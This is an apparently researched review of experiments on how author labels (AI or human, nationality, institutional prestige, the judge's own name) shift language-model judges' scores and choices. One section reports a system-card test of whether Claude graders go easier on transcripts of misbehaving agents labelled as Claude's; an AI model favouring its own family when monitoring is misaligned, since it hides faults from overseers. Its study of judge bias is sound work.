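For a rough counterpart in language models, Sun and colleagues measured attention in six open-weight models. Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) as it produces the next one. An answer has many more tokens than a label, so they divided the attention on each region by its length:

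density = total attention on the region / number of tokens in the region

When the models gave their ratings, attention density was higher on the label than on the answer in all six models, and higher for the human label than for the AI label. This resembles the eye-tracking result. But a placebo label, "[TAG]", often drew the most attention of all, while its trust scores stayed close to those under the human label. Heavy attention to a label therefore doesn't mean that the label raises the score. Some of the attention may come from the label's position or oddness.

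A measure of uncertainty fits the scores better. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model assigns to each possible rating *y* from 1 to 5, then its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

which is zero when the model is certain of one rating and highest when all five are equally likely. Entropy was highest under the AI label and about the same under the human label and the placebo. Both the scores and the entropy thus suggest that the AI label is the one that departs from the baseline, which would make the effect in this task more a penalty for AI than a bonus for humans. The small open-weight judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested reacted to placebo badges much as they did to real labels, so this may not hold for every judge.

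### Agreement, and the author's nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025) compared the AI label with nationality labels in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*). Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. Some conditions named no source, and others named "a person", an LLM or a person from a particular country.

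The preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* reports that attributing a statement to an LLM, rather than naming no source, lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2. Attributing it to "a person" lowered agreement slightly less in these three models. With o3-mini, both labels raised agreement, by 0.60 points for an LLM and 0.67 for a person. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale describes the pattern as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is strong wording for effects of less than one point. Agreement without labels was mostly around 95%, however, so labels had little room to raise it.

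Nationality had a much larger effect. Attribution to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points across all topics and by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine, and the other three models shifted in the same direction overall. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 likewise dropped from 95% to 0% on an argument for universal public healthcare when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal did not fit the American system.

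Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged these statements by the views they expected of the supposed author, though they add that training on politically sensitive topics could have had the same result. If the first explanation is right, the models were rating whether the argument suited its supposed author rather than the argument itself. In these examples, unlike the literary ones, the model stated its reason openly, so the failure to mention labels that Marioriyad and colleagues found is not universal.

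Retrieval systems fetch documents, answer questions from them and cite the ones they used, so an author label affects which document gets credit, not what score it receives. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues told models who had written each source document, then examined how sensitive the citations were to this information and whether they favoured one kind of author. Favouring human-labelled documents could be a sensible precaution if the model can't verify their claims, but it is a fault if two documents support the answer equally well and the label decides between them.

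### File names and current models

The labels so far were all explicit statements, and most of the judges are now old models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon with a filename as the only cue. Such cues could matter in practice because leading economics journals began using an AI tool in 2026 to check submissions, which arrive as named files.

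Popov used four of his own texts that had never been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an exam question on Cournot competition and part of a popular book. Each judge rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, with one decimal place and no explanation. Popov named the file either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He ran every combination of judge, text and file name 152 times, for a total of 10,944 calls.

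The preregistered comparison set the three AI names against the average of "Sergey" and the plain file name. By this measure the AI names cost a text 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but gained it 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's opposite sign looks like a preference for AI work. It looks different when the published contrasts are converted into average shifts from the plain file name:

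| Judge | AI names | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Sonnet gave a file higher marks when it had any name on it, and human and AI names scored almost the same. The other two judges raised their marks for people and lowered them for AI. Marks for Sergey and Chen differed by at most 0.05 points on average, far less than the nationality effects on political statements.

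A second study used 90 texts that the three companies' models had written from 30 briefs, including essays on Brexit and coffee and reports on Welsh property and Spanish road trips. Popov added the labels "v2" and "Catherine" and collected 25,920 ratings. This study compared AI names only with human names, and all three judges scored texts lower under the AI names, by 0.11 points (Sol), 0.12 (Sonnet) and 0.13 (Argon). Sonnet's effect therefore changed sign between the studies largely because the AI names were compared with something different, though the texts also differed.

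These averages hide much larger effects on individual texts. In the first study, Sonnet's marks for a file with Claude's name, compared with the same file under a rival's name, differed by:

- +0.75 on the exam answer
- −0.09 on the assignment
- −0.49 on the chess overview
- −0.56 on the book extract

The average of −0.10 makes it look as if the name hardly mattered. Argon's average difference between Chen and Sergey is also small because it combines a bonus of 0.24 for Chen on the exam answer with a penalty of 0.35 on the book extract.

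A tenth of a point on a 10-point scale is less trivial than it sounds, because the judges used so little of the scale. Every mark in the first study was between 2.5 and 6.8. The largest gap between file names for the same text was 0.85 points, from Sonnet, whose average marks for its best and worst texts were only 1.9 points apart. Sonnet also gave one of three marks (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies. With a judge like this, a small average shift means that a few marks changed by a point or more while most stayed the same.

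Popov divided the variation that labels caused into a persistent part, which is a label's average effect across texts, and a text-specific part. On the AI-written texts, the persistent part was 64% of the variance for Sol, 63% for Argon and 18% for Sonnet. He concludes that the text-specific part is frequently the stronger one, but by these figures that is true only of Sonnet. For Sonnet, at least, a fixed correction, such as adding 0.12 points to every paper with an AI's name on it, would leave most of the distortion in place.

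The effect of a name also depended on how the file reached the judge. Popov's provider removed the names of uploaded files, so he had to put them in the prompt as text. There, Claude's name raised Sonnet's mark for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When he ran Sonnet through Claude's own tools, the name made almost no difference for text in the prompt (5.57 and 5.58) and lowered the mark for an uploaded file from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an informal check with one text and one judge, but it is a reason to test author cues in the software that will be used for judging.

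In the second study, some judges also scored their own model family's texts higher. When texts had the plain file name, Sol and Argon scored their own family 0.34 and 0.55 points higher, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each author's quality, while Sonnet scored its own family 0.28 points lower. These effects are two to four times as large as the penalty for an AI name. Adding the family's name to its texts raised Argon's scores for them by a further 0.16 points, and the other judges' scores by only 0.02.

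### Small shifts and fairer judges

The bias of 34 percentage points among the models of early 2025 is a shift in choices, while the bias of about a tenth of a point in late 2026 is a shift in scores. A small shift in scores can produce a large shift in choices, so these results don't show that the bias is disappearing.

Suppose a judge considers two passages equally good, and that its score for each varies randomly by about 0.2 points (one standard deviation) from one reading to the next. Suppose also that a human label is worth 0.12 points more than an AI label, roughly the gap in Popov's second study. If the judge picks whichever passage scores higher on that reading, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28, and the human-labelled passage wins with probability

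Φ(0.12 / 0.28) ≈ 0.66

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A given passage would thus win 66% of the time under the human label and 34% under the AI label. That is a swing of about 33 points, almost as large as the one that Haverals and Martin reported for models. Real judges may not choose in this way, and few pairs of texts are exactly equal. But the example shows that the old and new results could come from judges with the same degree of bias.

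The tasks also differ in other ways. Haverals and Martin showed the judge both labels together, which encourages it to compare the authors, while Popov's judges saw one file name at a time. "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" is also harder to overlook than a word in a file name. Judging how well a text matches a literary style depends more on taste than rating an exam answer does. This probably matters, because Marioriyad and colleagues found that labels changed verdicts on stories much more than verdicts on factual answers.

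Comparing models within a single experiment is a better way to tell whether newer ones are less biased, but the existing results offer only hints. Of the 13 models that judged Queneau against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the strongest bias and the much newer Llama 4 Maverick had the weakest, though even Llama's bias was stronger than the human participants'. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still rated health advice as less trustworthy when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Running Popov's three judges on the Queneau passages, with the original labels and the same forced choice, would test far more directly whether newer models have improved.

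## Do rank, reputation and institution change a verdict?

A job title, a university or a publication record is a more direct clue to an author's ability than the label "human" or "AI". GPT-4o's preference for text by an "expert" over text of unknown origin was one sign that judges respond to such cues. The most careful tests come from the review of research papers, where an experimenter can give a judge a whole manuscript and change only the line about its author.

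In most audits, the judge gives one overall score that covers both what it can check in the manuscript and what it must take on trust, so not every response to an author's status is bias.

### Sixteen universities and nine judges

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) had nine language models each review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and rate them from 1 to 10. The conference had accepted half of the papers and rejected the other half. Every prompt named one author and one institution. Eight of the institutions rank high internationally, such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight rank lower, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and the University of Rostock in Germany.

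All nine judges favoured stronger institutions, although most comparisons of the same paper under two institutions ended in a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under the strong institution in 25.2% of comparisons and under the weak one in 7.4%. The figures were 15.3% and 6.2% for GPT-4o Mini, and only 1.7% and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Some of the institution effect may be a reaction to nationality. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave each author a name typical of the institution's country. Four of the weaker institutions are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, while all the stronger ones are in the United States, Europe or China. Changing the institution therefore often changed the author's apparent nationality too, and Germani and Spitale found that nationality alone can shift a model's judgment.

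The tests of rank and publication record avoid this problem because the name and institution stayed the same. In more than a quarter of cases, four of the judges, including GPT-4o Mini, rated an accepted paper higher when it was attributed to a senior principal investigator than when it was attributed to an undergraduate. They seldom did the reverse. Every judge also favoured an author with 100 publications in top venues over one with none. GPT-4o Mini and two others favoured the longer record more than 40% of the time on accepted papers. Gender had no consistent effect. GPT-4o Mini, for example, leaned slightly towards women's names, while Llama 3.1 8B leaned slightly towards men's.

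Some reviews mentioned the institution. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and another judge called Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". But Gemini never mentioned a strong institution.

### Hard and soft ratings

Many of the ties arise because the judges gave whole numbers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the number that the model actually writes, when it always picks its most probable output, the hard rating. For seven open-weight models they also calculated a soft rating from the probabilities behind that choice:

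soft rating = Σ *r* · *P*(*r*)

Here *r* is a whole number from 1 to 10, and *P*(*r*) is the probability the model assigns to it after writing its comments. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.70 to a 6 and 0.30 to a 7 under MIT's name, and 0.75 and 0.25 under Gondar's. The hard rating is 6 both times, which is a tie. The soft ratings are 6.30 and 6.25, which counts as a win for MIT.

With soft ratings, Ministral 8B favoured the strong institution in 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers, up from 4.3% with hard ratings. The paper interprets such jumps as a hidden bias that alignment training may have masked without removing. However, the weak institution's share also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Leaving out the ties shows how far each judge leaned when it had a preference at all:

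| Judge (accepted papers) | Ties, hard | Ties, soft | Strong institution's share of non-ties, hard | Strong institution's share of non-ties, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94.2% | 4.8% | 74% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 80.5% | 4.9% | 72% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.5% | 20.5% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 15.5% | 61% | 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 76.9% | 2.7% | 59% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B | 77.8% | 2.9% | 58% | 55% |
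| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5% | 12.5% | 56% | 60% |

The lean grew in two judges and shrank in five. Soft ratings mostly break ties, in roughly the same proportions as the hard ratings showed. Rounding can explain this even if alignment training masks nothing.

The soft ratings still matter in practice because a conference that ranks papers by probability-weighted scores, or averages many sampled reviews, would pick up differences that a single whole number hides. But these percentages can't show how large the differences are, because a gap of 0.01 counts as a win just as a gap of 2 does.

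### How large is the effect?

The largest shifts came from directly describing an institution's prestige. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 ICLR papers from 0 to 10. They then added a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task, saying that the paper came from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". The prestigious label raised scores by 0.25 points on average, and the lesser-known one lowered them by 0.72. The penalty affected papers of every standard, including those that ICLR had chosen for oral presentation.

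The paper's claim that the penalty was more than four times the size of the bonus holds only for Gemini, whose scores moved by +0.21 and −0.85. GPT 5.1's scores moved by +0.29 and −0.59, so its penalty was about twice its bonus. The design may exaggerate both effects, because the added sentence states the institution's standing outright, whereas a judge would have to infer it from a real affiliation. A judge might also take a remark in its instructions as a hint about how to grade, and the experiment had no placebo sentence to test for this.

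In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real universities and found much smaller effects. They had GPT-4o mini evaluate ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, both as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. They attributed the papers to authors at Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in the same state as one of them, which kept geography roughly constant. They used 40 author names and repeated each combination 50 times, collecting 402,500 responses.

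The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty was significant in the physical, biological and social sciences, even after correction for the number of tests. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers for these universities instead of 6.7%, a barely significant difference, and the editor's rejections hardly changed. Naming any author affected the reviewer's rejection rate more than the university did, lowering it by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers.

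One of the more robust findings was that the effect of gender on rejection recommendations depended on the university's prestige. The gap between women and men was 1.6 points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. Gender alone had no significant effect on rejections, so an audit that averaged over universities would have missed this.

Howell and colleagues call the prestige effect bias because the manuscripts were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about them. This is true because the experiment assigned affiliations at random, but the judge could not detect that. Whether its reaction was reasonable depends partly on its assumptions about universities. In a second test, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote 8,000 CVs for the same fictional authors and gave tenure far more often to those at the prestigious universities,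 although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. If the reviewing model makes similar assumptions, it is relying on an inaccurate picture of academic careers.

At least one audit, Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), found no effect of affiliation. It gave two open-weight models 165 papers from ICLR 2026, either anonymous or labelled with a prestigious or modest affiliation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average scores were 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for prestigious affiliations and 7.38 for modest ones. Pixtral-Large's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

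Alharbi also tested whether an author's status affects how closely a judge reads. He planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicted a table, and counted how many the judges caught. Affiliation made no significant difference to the number caught either.

The null result is weakened by how poorly these judges reviewed papers. They found only 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary review prompt. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8, but the models, when shown only the text, gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Scores that barely change with a paper's quality are unlikely to change much with anything else. The modest institutions were also invented, so the judges had no bad reputation to recall.

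Studies in other fields mostly found some effect. Howell and colleagues cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which models rated economics papers higher when they carried the names of prominent male authors and elite institutions than when the same papers were anonymous. Popov cites Rospocher (2026) for evidence that citation records and the tier of an institution affect judges' decisions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, however, cite a test of five open-source models, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that affiliation bias can be weak or insignificant.

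Most of these judges are now old. GPT-4o mini, the only reviewer in Howell and colleagues' audit, dates from July 2024. The newest models in the prestige audits described here are GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5. The cue affected both strongly, but it was unusually explicit. Popov tested judges that were current in autumn 2026, but his file names gave an author's name without any rank or institution.

### When lower status is an advantage

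Models do not favour high status in every decision. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who could share a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV with only one person. The models were choosing between people rather than judging work, but the study shows that the same cue can have the opposite effect when the question changes.

When the two people asking came from different regions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the one from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Most of this preference followed national income. In a statistical model that set the two countries' incomes equal, Claude's preference disappeared and GPT-4o's reversed. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North regardless of national income.

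The models often preferred a PhD candidate to more senior academics. GPT-4o chose a PhD candidate over an undergraduate, a postdoctoral researcher and a professor in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles, but for the CV it chose the tenured professor in 73% of decisions. When explaining their choices afterwards, the models cited need and career stage for PhD candidates, and credibility and accountability for professors.

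A pilot of the experiment had found no bias, because every model granted every request when the requests arrived one at a time. As with the hard ratings, the outcome was too coarse to show a preference that appeared with a finer measure.

### The Nobel laureate and the novice

Human reviewers respond to status as well. Huber and colleagues (2022) tested this with an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, his former PhD student, who had 42. According to the article *Pandora's Box*, the experimenters asked 3,300 researchers to review the paper and named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The share who agreed to review it was 38.5% with Smith's name, 30.7% with no name and 28.5% with Inoua's.

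People who agree to review a laureate's paper may differ from those who agree to review a novice's. The experimenters therefore took reviewers whose invitation had named no author and randomly assigned each of them one of the three versions. The version with Smith's name received the highest marks. Popov notes that his name improved reviewers' opinion even of the writing's clarity, which they could see for themselves.

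Existing studies do not yet show whether prestige sways models more or less than people. Haverals and Martin could make that comparison for AI labels because people and models judged the same passages. None of the prestige audits had people and models judge the same material, and Howell and colleagues say their results cannot show whether a model amplifies or reduces the human bias. A Nobel laureate and his former student are much further apart in reputation than two unknown authors at different universities. When the cues are less extreme, the human evidence is mixed too. A randomised trial at a leading economics journal found that hiding authors' identities lowered acceptance rates for those at top institutions, while Nielsen and colleagues (2021) found only weak evidence of status bias by country and institution in the review of abstracts.

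A fair test would give people and models the same manuscripts under the same author names. For each group, it would compare how much the names change the scores with how much the scores differ between good and bad papers.

### Which papers would cross the line?

A status cue changes a decision only when a paper's score is already close to the threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a threshold for each of four judges from its ratings of papers with no author information. They then added an institution and counted the papers that crossed the threshold:

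| Judge | Accept to reject, strong institution | Accept to reject, weak institution | Reject to accept, strong institution | Reject to accept, weak institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

Much of this movement is unrelated to prestige. The first judge changed 19% of papers from accept to reject even when the added institution was famous. The effect of prestige is the difference between the strong and weak columns, which is 2 to 7 percentage points in each direction. The threshold is also questionable. The conference accepted 31.7% of papers, but the experiment set its cut-off at the 31.7th percentile of ratings, which would normally accept about two-thirds.

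A rough calculation shows how much the size of the shift matters. Suppose a conference accepts the top 32% of papers, and a judge's scores without labels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If labels move the scores by the average amounts that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT 5.1, and the threshold stays fixed, about 28% of all papers would pass when labelled as from a "world-leading lab" and fail when labelled as from a "lesser-known institution". These are the papers that would have scored between 0.29 points below the threshold and 0.59 above it without a label. If the two labels were only 0.06 points apart, the gap that Alharbi measured for Qwen, the figure would be about 2%, or about 400 of the 19,814 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

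Such shifts rarely affect excellent or hopeless papers. This may be why Howell and colleagues found so little effect on rejections, since all ten papers in their study had already appeared in a selective journal. They expect a larger effect on unpublished work near the threshold, where reviewers are also most likely to disagree about quality.

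## Do judges go easier on work said to be their own, or the user's?

The authors in the experiments so far were third parties. A prompt can also attribute work to the judge itself or to the user asking for the verdict, and the judge might then favour it for reasons unrelated to reputation.

### Claude grading Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, including in its pre-release audits. If the reviewer went easier on Claude models, it could hide a fault in the model under review. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test for this. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts in which an AI agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. It scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt attributed them to Claude rather than to another frontier model.

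Anthropic had explained the design more fully in its earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The transcripts were synthetic and came from a weaker model of the Haiku class, which was different from all the models tested. A grader therefore had no work of its own to recognise, and any favouritism had to come from the label. There were four variants of the test, and in some of them the system prompt reminded the grader that it was Claude. The two system cards give these results:

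| Grader | Leniency towards transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that it was Claude |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Opus 4.7 | Present |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 0.1 points |

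Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. "Clear" seems to describe the bias's statistical certainty more than its size, because Anthropic called differences of up to 0.2 points in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "very marginal". The table is therefore weak evidence that the bias went away and came back.

Haiku 4.5 became more lenient when the system prompt reminded it of its own identity. This suggests that some of its leniency was favour towards itself, and not just a belief that Claude is a safe model, which a grader could hold without being Claude. But the reminder also repeated the name, so it may only have made the label harder to overlook.

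### Why a real name is ambiguous

A judge's response to its own name can be split into two parts:

shift = *R*(name) + *S*

*R* is the effect of the name's reputation, which any judge might respond to, and *S* is an extra effect that occurs only when the name is the judge's own. Scores from one judge are not enough to separate the two. With several judges, *R* can be estimated from how the others respond to the name, if the judges share roughly the same opinion of it.

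Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, collected data that allow a rough comparison of this kind. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for ten titles. The same three models then chose the best post for each title, with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels that rotated the names. The percentage of votes that each judge gave to the posts it had really written depended heavily on the name attached to them:

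| Judge | No name | As "ChatGPT" | As "Gemini" | As "Claude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50 | 45 | 26 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | – | 11 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 54 | 18 | 60 |

Only Claude voted for its own posts more often when they carried its own name, and Claude's name was popular with the other judges too. Gemini's votes for its own posts fell from 45% to 11% when they carried the name "Gemini", and rose to 51% when they carried Claude's name. ChatGPT also voted for its own posts slightly less often when they were correctly labelled.

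True labels raised the share of votes for Claude's posts by 13.3 percentage points when Claude judged and by 11 points when ChatGPT did. Reputation could therefore account for nearly all of Claude's apparent self-favour, leaving about 2 points for *S*. This is only a rough estimate, because the votes for each title add up to 100%, so any votes Gemini loses because of its name go to the other two.

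Under the first set of false labels in Saraf and colleagues' study, Gemini preferred posts labelled "Claude", and Claude preferred posts labelled "ChatGPT". These results do not support the paper's claim that the judges consistently favoured work they believed to be their own. The study used only ten titles and no significance tests, so even the ranking of the three names is uncertain. Reputations also change as companies release new models. In Popov's much newer test with file names, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not favour Claude's name on average.

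The effect of false labels also depended on the form of the question. They shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12.

### Taking away both the names and the prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the influence of reputation by using labels that named no model: "your own selection" and "another language model". In the main experiments, they also removed the influence of writing style by having judges rate material that no model had written.

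Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received a list of 200 ready-made story constraints, which were single sentences describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for one story and did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections in all. No model wrote the story itself. The same ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) and dimensionality (how far the constraints depend on one another).

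The selections still partly revealed which model had made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the selections had no phrasing or sentence structure that a judge could find familiar.

In the first experiment, the judges saw no labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, while Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models marked their own selections down by 0.67 and 0.90. Kimi's large gap is less suspicious than it looks, because nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. To allow for such differences, the analysis used this model:

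score = *b*₀ + *b*_S·*S* + *u*(judge) + *u*(selector) + *u*(selection) + error

Here *S* is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The *u* terms account for differences in how strict the judges are and how well the models choose, and for repeated ratings of the same selection. After these adjustments, *b*_S measures how much a judge favours its own work.

With all ten judges, *b*_S was +0.18 points and statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Such a judge can appear biased without favouring anyone. If its own selections are poor, the statistical model predicts low scores for them, so the judge's usual 6 looks like favouritism.

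Excluding judges after seeing their scores is open to objection, so the paper also reports an analysis that keeps all ten and lets the size of the self-preference differ between them. The estimate is still +0.18, but the 95% interval now runs from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The paper concludes that self-preference disappears under controls, but this analysis supports only the weaker claim that there was no reliable tendency across judges. Individual judges may still have favoured or penalised their own work.

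### "Your own selection"

The second experiment added the labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs, each made up of one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge had rated the two almost equally in the first experiment, within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each criterion. It then rated every selection under both labels, three times each, for a total of 4,800 ratings across the ten judges. This is a two-by-two design, because it combines two true sources with two claimed ones. The average scores were:

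| Who really made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The paper's regression has the form given earlier. Subtracting values in the table reproduces its coefficients, which are 0.43 points for the label (4.91 − 4.48), 0.02 for true source (4.50 − 4.48) and −0.01 for their interaction (0.42 − 0.43). Only the label coefficient is statistically significant.

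The coefficient for true source is near zero partly because the experiment paired selections of similar quality. That design did not guarantee the near-zero interaction, which means that a false claim of authorship worked as well as a true one. The judges therefore showed no sign of detecting the false labels.

The label had a larger effect on dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than on tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). To find out whether the judges were rewarding their own work or penalising others', the paper compared each judge's labelled scores with its unlabelled scores from the first experiment:

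| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

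All ten judges scored selections higher when told the work was their own than when told it was another model's. Six both raised scores for their supposed own work and lowered scores for work attributed to another model. Claude and DeepSeek reliably did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second.

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two-thirds of the gap was a penalty for other models' work. Some of that penalty may be for AI work in general. Judges often give work a lower score just because it is labelled as an AI's, and the "another language model" label showed that an AI had chosen the constraints, while the unlabelled prompt did not indicate who had. A third label, such as "a human writer", would help to separate a penalty for other models' work from a penalty for any AI work.

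A follow-up with research proposals found a smaller effect. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a uniform style. Calling a proposal the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story constraints. Novelty rose by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but feasibility fell by 0.12. Simple favoritism toward the judge's own work would not explain that drop. The label may instead trigger assumptions about language models' proposals, for example that their ideas are more novel than practical, although the label "another language model" should then have had the same effect.

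### A higher rating, but the same correction

A small change in a rating matters only if it changes a decision. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) tested ratings and decisions separately in *Labels, Sources and Routes*. The prompt attributed an answer to the model itself, to another assistant or to an undisclosed source. In one task the model rated the answer's reliability from 1 to 7, and in another it chose whether to keep or replace the answer.

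Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher on average when it was labelled as the model's own than when it was labelled as another model's (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). Compared with an undisclosed source, the "own" label raised the score by about 0.06 points and the "other" label lowered it by about 0.05, though the true effect of the "other" label could be zero. The gap is a quarter of the one Chae and colleagues found on a scale of the same length. One likely reason is that the reliability of an answer is easier to check than the originality of an unwritten story.

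In the matching correction task, the models replaced every wrong answer, whatever its label. This is weak evidence about bias, because when the models correct every error, their correction rates can't differ between labels.

Satla and Nagaraj therefore also used 60 reasoning questions on which the models made some mistakes. In one, a meeting has moved to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924", and the model has to give today's date. The prompt supplies a wrong answer, 17 September, and states that the model provided it. For wrong answers like this one, the differences between the "own" and "other" labels were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

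| Model versions | Rating | Percentage corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 18 mostly older versions, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.18) | +0.11 (−1.25 to 1.45) |
| 10 versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14) | +1.48 (−0.99 to 4.25) |
| 13 versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and o3 | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.21 (−0.82 to 1.41) |

Models in the older group rated wrong answers higher when the answers were presented as their own, but corrected them just as often as answers attributed to others. In the newer groups, even the rating gap is close to zero, though these groups contain only OpenAI models and were tested with different settings.

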